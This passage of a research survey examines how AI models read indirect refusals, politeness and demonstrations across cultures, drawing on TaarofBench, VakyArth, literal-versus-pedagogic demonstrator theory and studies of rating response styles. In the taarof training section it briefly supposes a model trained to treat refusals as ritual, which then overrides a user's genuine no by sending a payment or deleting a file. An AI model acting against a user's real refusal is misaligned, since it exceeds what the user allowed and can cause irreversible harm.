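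Some figures in the paper are inconsistent. Two variations on each of 100 original scenarios would make 300 scenarios, not 450. DeepSeek V3's overall score of 56.2% is also slightly too high. It scored 36.6% on seven-tenths of the test, so even a perfect score on the rest would bring its overall score to only 55.6%. These errors are too small to cast doubt on the main result.

### Knowing a custom and applying it

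When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, every model did better where taarof was expected. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, DeepSeek V3 32.0, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The researchers describe DeepSeek V3 as the most improved, but their figures show a larger gain for GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 reached 68.6%, above the heritage speakers' score in English.

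Weak language skill cannot explain the poor scores in English, since English is the language these models usually handle best. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but did not apply it in English, even though the prompts set the scene in Iran. Removing the mention of Iran changed their scores little, but it lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5. An assistant may therefore take an Iranian more literally in English than in Persian. The Thai employees' reports of different habits in Thai and English suggest that some users switch norms along with the language, but others surely carry the habits of one language into the other.

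Some correct answers were also given for the wrong reasons. In matched scenarios, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. The explanations for these replies often relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that men should pay, even though the custom applied equally to both sexes.

TaarofBench scores are less direct evidence about preference inference than they appear. Only 25.5% of the scenarios test whether a model recognises a ritual phrase and responds suitably. In 43.9% the model has to begin the ritual itself, and in 30.6% it has to return a courtesy the user has begun. A model that accepts the boss's coffee too quickly has broken a custom, but it hasn't misjudged what the boss wants. The headline scores combine all three kinds of scenario, so they mostly measure whether a model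 can behave like a polite Iranian. The taxi example is closer to preference inference, because the passenger has to work out whether the driver wants the fare.

In a harder scenario, a boss suggests a team dinner of sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood, and custom expects the employee not to bring up dietary needs straight away. If people also held back with an assistant planning the dinner, the assistant would have no statement to interpret and would learn about the allergy only by asking everyone. TaarofBench does not cover whether Iranians practise taarof with software at all.

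### Teaching a model taarof

Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach the custom to Llama 3 8B. They kept 105 scenarios for testing and built 532 training examples from the other 345. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce suitable replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies without a separate reward model. They also tried putting 12 worked examples in the prompt.

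| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

DPO more than doubled the score where taarof was expected, bringing it close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The abstract gives the gains from supervised fine-tuning and DPO as 21.8% and 42.3%, but these are percentage points. Such a large gain from a few hundred examples suggests that the behaviour is easy to teach once somebody has written it down. The gain may also overstate how well the method works, because the same authors wrote the training and test scenarios, which covered the same customs.

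This kind of training could teach a model to treat every refusal as a ritual. Scores did not fall where taarof was out of place, but judging by the percentages, there were only 27 such test scenarios, of which the DPO model got 19 right, up from 17. The experiment also did not test how the trained model treats someone from elsewhere who says no and means it. Overriding a real refusal can do more harm than accepting a ritual one, because the assistant may send a payment or delete a file against the user's wishes, whereas giving up too early leaves the user without some help.

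Training on more Persian text does not have the same effect. Dorna, a model with that training, scored 40.7% where taarof was expected, slightly below ordinary Llama 3. Sakhaeirad and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven models of modest size on 315 questions about Persian superstitions, customs and etiquette. The models averaged 76.7% on factual questions and 55.4% when they had to apply such knowledge to a situation. Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 73% of descriptions of people breaking a custom, while a version with further Persian training rejected only 30%. The Persian version also accepted more of the correct descriptions (91% against 63%), so it had mostly become more likely to accept any description. Few of these questions concern refusals, but the results support the view that a model can answer factual questions about a custom without being able to apply that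 knowledge.

Nobody appears to have published TaarofBench scores for 2026 models. Models have improved a great deal on indirect requests since 2024, so scores from that year are a poor guide to how current models handle taarof.

### Soft refusals in other languages

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to testing whether models understand a refusal. It tests five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B, on 578 items written in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one Hindi item, a woman answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try"). Native speakers hear a polite no, but models predicted she would come. In a Malayalam item, a young relative accepts cash at a wedding while saying it wasn't necessary, and models took the remark as a real refusal.

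A literal reading mistakes a no for a yes in the Hindi case and a yes for a no in the Malayalam case, so no general rule, such as treating polite refusals as weaker than they sound, would correct both. A model has to have learned the particular phrase or take into account what the person does, such as taking the money.

When models chose a wrong interpretation from a list, they picked the literal one 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The test format made a big difference to accuracy. Given four interpretations of a speech act such as a refusal or a request, Gemma 4 31B chose correctly every time in three of the languages and 89% of the time in Tamil. It scored only 45% to 67% when it had to judge whether a single statement followed from the speaker's words, contradicted them or did neither. Each of these scores is based on only about ten items, but they suggest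 that the model can recognise an intended meaning more easily than it can work one out, as it must when it reads a user's message.

The wrong predictions about the invitation and the wedding money are mistakes about what a person wants, most likely caused by missing knowledge of local phrases. The models' language skill also contributes. The main test used Latin letters, as many Indians do when they type, and accuracy on the multiple-choice items was 70.6%, compared with 76.5% in the languages' own scripts. Singh and colleagues don't report human scores, so it is hard to know how many native speakers would agree with every answer.

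AI systems that evaluate other AI systems can also miss a refusal. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), models often declined harmful requests in Persian by explaining before they refused, or by offering a legal alternative without stating a refusal. In English they usually began with "I cannot". A model acting as judge failed to recognise Persian refusals unless they came at the start of the response. The testers suggest the indirect style may reflect norms in Persian training data that can make a flat refusal seem rude. However, the judge also missed explicit refusals in the middle of a response, so it may have relied on where refusals usually appear in English.

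### Prompt tone and the quality of answers

Separate studies test whether models give better answers to polite prompts. They keep the task clear and vary only the tone, so they do not test whether a model understands what someone wants. In an early example, *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin and colleagues tested eight levels of politeness in each of English, Chinese and Japanese. Rude prompts often led to worse performance, excessive flattery did not reliably help, and the best level of politeness differed between languages. *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Dobariya and Kumar, in which GPT-4o did slightly better on multiple-choice questions when the prompts were rude than when they were polite.

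*No Universal Courtesy* reports a larger experiment with PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts came in five tones, from "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain how quantum entanglement works?" to "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." Five models answered each prompt three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite conversation and once after a rude one, which produced 22,500 responses. The models included GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the results describe their behaviour as of January 2026.

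The paper recommends courteous or direct prompts in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish, but its statistical tests support only the Spanish advice. In Spanish, answers to challenging prompts ("Seriously? You don't already know…") scored 0.068 higher than answers to friendly ones on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, the prompt's tone had no reliable effect, though answers scored 0.030 higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one. In Hindi, neither the tone nor the earlier conversation had a reliable effect.

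Even the Spanish result should be read with caution. The score averages eight automatic measures, including coherence, grammar, conciseness and readability. At least two of them rely on tools designed for English, a reading-ease formula and a grammar checker. None of them tests whether an answer is correct. The responsiveness measure compares the answer with the wording of the prompt, so a fluent edit could score very well even if it cut far less than the user wanted.

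## Teaching styles and learning from demonstrations

A user can also show an assistant what to do. Someone who finds it awkward to ask for heavy cuts might paste in an old 1,000-word draft next to their own 500-word edit, which removed most of the examples but left every footnote alone. If they chose this pair to teach the assistant their taste, they probably want footnotes kept. If it was just the last thing they edited, the untouched footnotes are much weaker evidence, because they may have run out of time before reaching them.

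Researchers call demonstrators literal if they just do the task well, and pedagogic if they act to inform a learner. The observation model of a system that learns from demonstrations has to assume one or the other, or some mixture. If societies differ in how often people teach by demonstration, or in how they do it, the same assumption could work in one place and fail in another.

### Grass or pavement

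In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that watches a person walk to a goal. The robot knows that walking on pavement is fine but doesn't know whether walking on grass is. If grass is fine, the routes over grass and pavement are equally good.

| | Grass is fine | Grass is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | Takes either route, half the time each | Takes the pavement |
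| Pedagogic person | Always takes the grass, to show that it is fine | Takes the pavement |

If the person walks on the grass, any robot can conclude that grass is fine. If the person takes the pavement, the conclusion depends on whether the robot assumes the person is literal or pedagogic. Suppose that grass was equally likely to be fine or off limits beforehand. A robot that assumes a literal person puts the probability that grass is fine at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33%. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person puts it at zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were fine.

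Either robot can be wrong about which kind of person it is learning from. If the person is literal, the pedagogic robot becomes certain that grass is off limits even though there is a one in three chance that it is fine. The literal robot makes the opposite error with a pedagogic person, staying unsure after the demonstration has settled whether grass is off limits, but its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask.

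Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, give a formula for how a teacher chooses a demonstration $d$ to convey a reward $r$:

$$P_{\text{show}}(d \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{d'} P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid d')^{\alpha}}$$

Here $P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid d)$ is the probability that a literal learner assigns to the right reward after seeing $d$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative option. When grass is fine, a literal learner assigns the right reward a probability of 100% after seeing a walk on grass and 33% after seeing a walk on pavement. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ therefore walks on the grass 75% of the time, and one with $\alpha = 3$ does so 96% of the time. The same formula explains why someone teaching even numbers would pick 2, 18 and 202 over 2, 2 and 2, although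 both sets contain only even numbers.

### Four pairings of person and robot

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a general version of this kind of problem as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore has a reason to act in ways that reveal the reward function, and the robot has a reason to expect this. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger versions of the game. In their solutions, the person teaches, the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching, and the person ends up better off.

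*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this idea. It describes a robot that runs three simulations before it acts: a person who works alone, a robot that learns from that person, and a person who teaches that robot.

All of this depends on the person actually teaching. Milli and Dragan ask which wrong assumption does less harm. Let $U_{PL}$ be the shared payoff when a pedagogic person meets a literal robot, and label the other three pairs in the same way, with the person's letter first. They prove that

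$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. By definition, the pedagogic robot responds to a pedagogic person as well as any robot could, so swapping in the literal robot cannot help.
2. The pedagogic person is someone who has adapted to the literal robot. The proof assumes that adapting never makes things worse, so going back to literal behaviour cannot help.
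3. The literal robot responds to a literal person as well as any robot could, so swapping in the pedagogic robot cannot help.

The two mismatched pairs rank second and last. When the person teaches but the robot doesn't expect it, the pair does at least as well as when the robot expects teaching but the person doesn't teach. This holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff, even if the person teaches imperfectly.

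Milli and Dragan say that the pedagogic robot with a literal person "always" does worse, but their inequalities allow ties. If the robots in the grass example only have to name the more likely answer, both are right every time with a pedagogic person and 75% of the time with a literal one. The pedagogic robot's overconfidence does harm only if the robot could have done something else when unsure, such as asking.

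The ranking also doesn't show which robot is better on average. Suppose the four payoffs, in the order above, were 100, 60, 55 and 50. The pedagogic robot would score 40 points more than the literal robot with each person who teaches and 5 fewer with each person who doesn't, so it would do better on average if more than one person in nine taught. The theorem guarantees only that the literal robot's worst case is no worse than the pedagogic robot's. To choose between them, a developer would need to know how many people teach and how closely they match the model of a teacher.

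### Sixty people and coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. One group just played for points. The other group was also told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the points this person earned would be added to their own as a bonus.

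The first group took efficient routes. People in the teaching group made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. Ho and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm that did not account for teaching inferred the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from the efficient ones. This result agrees with the second step of the proof.

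The robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions each person had. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot should do best with teachers, but it did slightly worse with them than the literal robot did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The literal robot was therefore at least as good a choice for both groups.

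This surprised Milli and Dragan, because the pedagogic robot used a leading model from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these demonstrations. When they simulated teachers who followed that model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. The real teachers must have departed from the model.

One possibility is that some people asked to teach did not really teach. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

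In another model, each person could switch between teaching and just playing from one move to the next. The best single setting for the whole group was an even split, at which the pedagogic robot still reached 97% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had their own mixture, so differences between individuals reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one, so mixed behaviour explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and that these departures affect the literal robot less. Giving the pedagogic robot the mixture model did not help it.

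People who intend to teach may also do it badly. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on how to demonstrate a movement to a robot. The robot's learning improved by 89% on the movement the novices practised and by 70% on movements they had not seen.

These results come from a small grid and one group of online workers who were teaching another person, so they don't show how people teach software. But annotators who write example responses for an AI assistant are in a similar position, because they know a system will learn from them. They too probably vary in how much they write to teach.

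### Better predictions, worse inferences

A model that better predicts how people demonstrate can be worse at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example that has two goals, A and B, and three possible actions, x, y and z. Of three people with goal A, two do x and one does y. Of six people with goal B, two do y and four do z.

| | People with goal A | People with goal B |
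|---|---|---|
| Model 1 expects | x 2/3, y 1/3 | y 1/3, z 2/3 |
| Model 2 expects | x 2/3, y 1/3 | y 2/3, z 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the behaviour exactly and makes the observed actions four times as probable as Model 2 does. But x and z reveal the goal under either model, so only the three people who did y matter for inference. One of them had goal A and two had goal B. If the two goals start out equally likely, Model 1 puts the chance of each at 50% after seeing y, so it gives the three true goals a joint probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. Model 2 gives them 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 14.8%. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result, but the claim holds without it.)

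The example works because both models treat the goals as equally common, although B is twice as common as A, and Model 2's mistake about behaviour happens to offset that error. With the right starting probabilities, Model 1 would do better, by 14.8% to 12.8%. The same result can occur even with the right probabilities if a model captures habits unrelated to the goal, such as how fast people walk, but misjudges habits that reveal the goal.

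A developer who adapts a system to a new country could easily run into this problem. If the adapted model predicts local users' demonstrations better, it may have learned only their habits. The developer would still have to give some users a known goal and check whether the system infers it.

### How common teaching is

The pedagogic robot's mistakes depend on how many demonstrators teach, so it matters whether that number varies between societies. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it does, partly because they define teaching differently.

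Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue that humans are born ready to learn from teachers, a theory they call natural pedagogy. Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, list its three elements. Infants notice signals, such as eye contact, that someone is addressing them. They then expect the person to refer to something, and they assume that what they learn applies to all things of that kind. If an adult makes eye contact with an infant and cuts with a knife, the infant would learn something about knives in general. *The cultural evolution of teaching* objects that the evidence for inborn dispositions is unsound. For example, infants do not consistently prefer direct eye contact to an averted gaze.

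The anthropologist David Lancy concluded from accounts by anthropologists and historians that teaching is rare in most societies, even if teaching means only deliberate demonstration. Barbara Rogoff has contrasted schools with a Mayan community where children learn by watching, listening and joining in adult work. If they are right, a robot that expects to be taught would often be watching people who are just doing their work.

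Hewlett and Roulette (2016) reply in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* that such accounts model teaching on Western schooling. They define teaching broadly, as changing one's behaviour to help someone else learn, which is close to a definition Michelle Kline has proposed. Shouting "snake" to warn people doesn't count, even if a child learns from it.

Researchers filmed ten Aka infants in central Africa, aged 12 to 14 months, for about an hour each and found 169 instances of teaching. Caregivers used pointing, eye contact or similar cues to pass on skills or knowledge 41 times, and demonstrated a task 30 times. They taught infants to dig for yams, use a knife and hold a baby. Nearly half the teaching episodes lasted less than three seconds, and none included the sing-song speech that Western parents often use with babies.

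The count depends heavily on how teaching is defined. Caregivers explained something in words only six times, so a researcher who looked only for spoken lessons would have found almost no teaching. The infants also spent more time practising skills (9.4 minutes each on average) than being taught (3.8 minutes).

The sample was small, and a civil war kept Hewlett and Roulette from returning to film more families. They also filmed mostly when adults were relaxing in camp, which may have raised the amount of teaching they recorded. However, *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* also reports teaching at every age of childhood, alongside imitation, observation and play.

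Teaching in this broad sense therefore seems very widespread, while long spoken lessons are not. A system that treated a demonstration as teaching only after a phrase such as "let me show you" might miss much of the teaching that Aka caregivers do. However, all these studies concern adults teaching children, and people may demonstrate differently to a machine.

### What a teacher leaves out

Young children make the same kind of inference as the pedagogic robot, which treats a walk on pavement as evidence about grass. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers in a science museum a toy with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. Some children saw an adult say "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and make it squeak. Others saw the same lesson, but the adult cut it short after remembering another task.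 Others saw an adult find the squeak by accident, and the rest saw no demonstration.

| | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 53% | 1.3 |
| Accidental discovery | 38% | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | not compared | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them, so a lesson about one function is evidence that there are no others. An accidental demonstration or an interrupted lesson doesn't provide that evidence.

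In a second experiment with 64 children, those who overheard a lesson given to another child also explored less, finding 0.75 other functions on average, compared with 1.31 for those who overheard the same lesson given to an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that children draw the inference when they think the pupil knows about as much as they do, though they may have just paid more attention to the other child. AI models also learn from lessons meant for someone else, such as online tutorials, whose writers may leave out what they expect their readers to know.

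The effect depends on details of the lesson. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* reports that instruction reduced preschoolers' exploration only when it was combined with a demonstration. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* reviews evidence that children copy pointless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

Most of the children in Bonawitz and colleagues' study were white and middle-class, and they might have learned to treat lessons as complete because adults constantly teach such children. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues tested this in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* (2016). They studied 36 children from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults give young children little explicit instruction, and 30 from a large American city. The children were between two and three and a half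 years old. An experimenter either showed them one function of a toy or used it absent-mindedly during a phone call.

Children in both groups explored less after the lesson than after the phone call. The Mayan children tried 4.2 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.4 after the call, while the American children tried 2.9 and 5.5. The lesson seems to have affected the American children more, but chance could easily explain the difference in effect between the groups. With only 15 to 19 children in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

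Experience may still matter. Among Mayan children who saw the lesson, the older half spent 85% of their play on the function they had seen, compared with 49% for the younger half. American children showed no such trend. Adults in these villages talk to children more directly as the children grow, which might explain the trend, but the finding is based on 17 children.

Shneidman and colleagues also review studies that found clearer differences. How much American infants imitated depended on whether an adult gave cues that she was addressing them, but these cues did not affect how much Yucatec Mayan infants imitated. Mayan schoolchildren in Guatemala were more likely than American children to learn a skill by watching someone teach it to another child. Children in many cultures may therefore be sensitive to teaching but differ in how much attention they give to lessons and to everyday activity.

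### Treating a signal as deliberate

Whether a pedagogic robot would work everywhere depends on whether adults in different places leave things out on purpose when they demonstrate, and none of these studies measured that. The experiments, including those with Mayan children, test how children interpret adults. An AI system is in the child's position and has to interpret adults itself, so it matters how those adults demonstrate.

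Omissions, corrections and examples all raise this problem:

| What the assistant sees | If the user is teaching | If the user is just editing |
|---|---|---|
| An omission: the footnotes are unchanged | Footnotes should stay | The user may not have reached them |
| A correction: the user rewrites one heading | The other headings are fine | The user fixed the one they noticed |
| An example: a short draft in a formal tone | Both the length and the tone are worth copying | The tone may have suited only that piece |

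To use the middle column, a system has to assume that the user knows what they want, was free to show all of it, and chose what to show based on what the assistant already knew. Whatever the user's culture, the second assumption fails if they are busy, and the third fails if they don't know what the assistant can do.

Local teaching habits could also violate these assumptions. Aka caregivers used disapproval mainly to stop infants from hitting people, taking too much food or causing accidents. They taught tool use mostly by drawing infants' attention to it and demonstrating. A learner that treated the absence of correction as approval would probably be too confident that it was holding a knife correctly. This is an inference from the recordings, since Hewlett and Roulette did not test what the infants concluded.

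The grass example illustrates how large the error could be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of demonstrators teach in one community and 20% in another, and that the rest in both are literal. After a demonstrator walks on pavement, the probability that grass is fine is 9% in the first community and 29% in the second. A system tuned to the first community would be too sure that grass is off limits if it were used in the second. If it assumed that everyone was literal, it would estimate 33%, which is close for the second community but too high for the first.

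Nobody appears to have tested a system that assumes its demonstrators are teaching on people from several cultures. The closest study, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained systems on how 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States played a cooking game. Each player could give onions to a partner in a worse position, but doing so lowered their own score. In the first round, Latino players gave away 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players gave away 0.14. A system trained on the Latino players' moves placed more value on sharing than one trained on the White players' moves, and gave more away in a simulated donation task.

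The learning method assumed that players' moves reflected what they valued. Oliveira and colleagues did not ask players about their intentions, and they acknowledge that the inferred rewards still need checking against each group's actual values. Players could have valued helping equally but differed in whether they took the partner's exclamation mark as a request. Group membership also revealed little about any one player. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that race, gender, age and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

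The game also gave players no reason to teach, so it cannot show whether the two groups demonstrate differently when they know a system is learning from them. Researchers could test this by repeating the coloured-tile experiment in several countries. They assign the goal themselves in that experiment, so they can count how often each robot infers it correctly.

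## Ratings, thumbs and signs of dissatisfaction

A user who wanted 500 words and got a 900-word draft might score it 3 out of 5, click a thumbs-down button or type "shorter". Developers use these reactions to compare models and train new ones. But a 3 from one person can express the same opinion as a 1 from another, and some disappointed users close the window without giving feedback.

### Extreme, middle and agreeing responses

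Survey researchers have worried since the 1940s about people's habits of using a rating scale in a certain way whatever the question. They call these habits response styles. Some people favour the ends of the scale (extreme responding), some favour the midpoint (middle responding), and some tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence).

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared more than 5,000 eleventh-grade students in four countries. The students used seven-point scales to answer 57 questions, such as how much they liked mathematics and how worried they were about schoolwork.

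| | Students | Answers at the midpoint | Answers at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 944 | 30% | 23% |
| Taiwan | 1,357 | 26% | 22% |
| Canada | 687 | 22% | 23% |
| United States | 2,174 | 21% | 26% |

Chen and colleagues call these differences small, but that is debatable for use of the midpoint. Their figures imply that Japanese and American students differed by 0.86 standard deviations in how often they chose the midpoint, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. Nationality accounts for about 10% of the variation between students in midpoint use, but only about 2% in use of the ends of the scale. The Canadian students chose the ends no more often than the Japanese or Taiwanese students.

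In all three countries where the researchers asked about individualism, students who leaned towards it used the ends of the rating scale more and generally used the midpoint less. The correlations were at most 0.24, so individualism explained less than 6% of the variation in how students within any country used the scale.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether these habits had distorted the comparisons between countries. They first merged the three points on each side of the scale, so that a 5 and a 7 counted the same, and then also dropped the midpoint answers. Their index of how much the four countries differed hardly changed, averaging 0.20 on the original scale, 0.22 after the first step and 0.20 after the second. This suggests that East Asian and American students really did hold different opinions about school.

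However, the number of questions on which Canadians and Americans differed significantly fell from 27 to 16. Response style distorted comparisons more where the real differences were small, as they may well be when a developer compares users' satisfaction with the same assistant in two countries. The method also can't correct for acquiescence, because someone who agrees with everything is still counted as agreeing.

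A wider survey shows why "Asian" is too broad a category for interpreting ratings. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarises a study of 26 countries published in 2006. Respondents in Japan agreed least and chose the middle of the scale most often. Those in China and Hong Kong also often chose the middle and avoided the ends, while those in Malaysia and India did nearly the reverse. Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Responses also varied within countries, with ethnic Chinese respondents born in Malaysia generally falling between Malay respondents and those in China.

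*Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) provides the best estimate of how much response styles vary within cultural groups. The study covered 7,122 adults in 55 cultural groups across 33 nations. About a quarter of the variation in both acquiescence and extreme responding was between groups, and the rest was between individuals in the same group. A quarter is a lot for a cultural difference, but a person's group is still a poor guide to what that person means by a rating of 3.

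The design of the scale matters too. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, asked students in 16 countries how much they valued various features of a job:

| | Five-point scale | Seven-point scale | Change in country differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle answers | 21.2% | 13.2% | −69% |
| Extreme answers | 28.2% | 23.2% | −43% |
| Agreeing answers | 67.9% | 71.5% | −28% |
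| Disagreeing answers | 10.3% | 14.6% | −34% |

The last column uses the F statistic, which compares variation between countries with variation within them. The paper reports a fall of 57% for extreme answers, but its F values give 43%. More points on the scale let people express mild or fairly strong views, which reduced differences between countries in the use of the middle and ends of the scale more than differences in agreement. The scale's length wasn't the only thing that changed, because undergraduates answered the five-point version and older MBA students answered a longer seven-point one.

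The wording of labels can shift ratings even when people have the same rating habits. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which people judged the strength of rating labels. The English "good" and "very good" scored 74 and 87, while their Japanese translations scored 91 and 101. A Japanese user could therefore decide that the Japanese label for "good" is too strong for an edit that an English speaker would call good. Using a second language can also shift ratings. Harzing's 2006 study found that people with weaker English chose the middle of the scale more often and the ends less often on English questionnaires.

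### Habit or opinion

Researchers still disagree about whether these patterns are errors to remove. *People Use Scales Differently* (He, Chi and van de Vijver, 2021) describes one position that treats response style as a nuisance and another that treats it as substance. If people in one country give more extreme answers because they hold firmer views, correcting for this would erase a real difference.

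Questions of fact can help test whether response styles simply reflect people's opinions, since a firm opinion should matter less to the answer. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) found a general response style in answers to such questions that varied across countries much as it had for attitudes. This suggests that opinion is not the whole explanation. The style was also stronger among people with less education, and when a third person was present or there was background noise, all factors that have little to do with what someone thinks of the subject.

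*Response styles and personality traits* (2014) reports that countries' response styles are related to other national characteristics, such as how competitive people are. It concludes that response style is meaningful in itself, as a culturally influenced tendency to amplify or moderate one's answers. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, may come partly from communication norms. In their data, it was higher in cultures that valued harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, perhaps because disagreeing with a questionnaire feels a little like disagreeing with a person.

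These positions are compatible. A person can moderate a rating for the same reason that they hedge a request. When they do, a developer should correct for it in both cases, because the milder score or wording does not reflect a weaker wish.

Researchers also disagree about the size of the effect. *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) compared countries' average scores on 18 measures, including anxiety, self-esteem and commitment to an employer. If people in some countries agreed with everything, those countries would score high on all 18, and the measures would correlate. The average correlation was only 0.096 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.146). Yet Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates of national acquiescence from different surveys correlated at 0.5 to 0.7.

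Averaging can explain most of this gap. The earlier work added up answers to many unrelated questions, so the opinions tended to cancel out and the habit remained. If single measures correlate at 0.096, the standard formula for combining them implies that two separate averages of 18 measures each would correlate at about 0.66. A habit can therefore be hard to detect in one question and still shift an average over many, which is the kind of figure a developer would use to compare countries. The estimate of 0.096 is rough because some of the 18 measures really are related. Positively related measures, such as fair treatment at work and commitment to an employer, would raise it, while negatively related ones, such as anxiety and self-esteem, would lower it.

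Even if response styles are real, a developer can't rely on one correction per country. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in style changed with the format of the question. Smith and colleagues had people read a short description of someone and rate how similar they were to that person. Acquiescence in this format had little to do with acquiescence on ordinary agree–disagree questions, and it was highest in cultures that valued self-reliance, consistency and self-interest. Extreme responding was much more consistent across the two formats. An adjustment for extreme responding therefore has a reasonable chance of working on a new scale, but one for acquiescence probably needs to be estimated again.

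### Two raters, three answers

Suppose two raters score responses A and B from 0 to 100, much as people in many countries did for a dataset called PRISM:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate rater | 55 | 45 |
| Emphatic rater | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 27.5 | 72.5 |

B wins by 45 points, although each response was one rater's favourite. If the developer records only which response each rater preferred, the result is a tie. If the developer counts any score above 60 as approval, B gets one approval and A gets none, because the moderate rater never gives a score that high.

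In a larger group of people like these two, B would have the higher average if more than one in eleven were emphatic raters, even though everyone else preferred A. If the two styles are more common in different countries, averaging the ratings can favour one country's taste without anyone intending it.

A common remedy is to standardise each rater's scores:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j}{\sigma_j}$$

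Here $s_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives response $i$, $\bar{s}_j$ is that rater's average score, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that rater's scores. The moderate rater's scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so A becomes +1 and B becomes −1. The emphatic rater's scores have the same average but a standard deviation of 50, so A becomes −1 and B becomes +1. A and B now both average zero, and the emphatic rater no longer counts ten times as much as the moderate one.

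This is the right result if the two raters feel equally strongly and only use the scale differently. But the moderate rater may hardly care, while the emphatic rater finds A insulting. B is then arguably the better choice, but standardising has removed the difference in strength of feeling that favoured it. This always happens when each rater gives only two scores, because any two different scores become +1 and −1.

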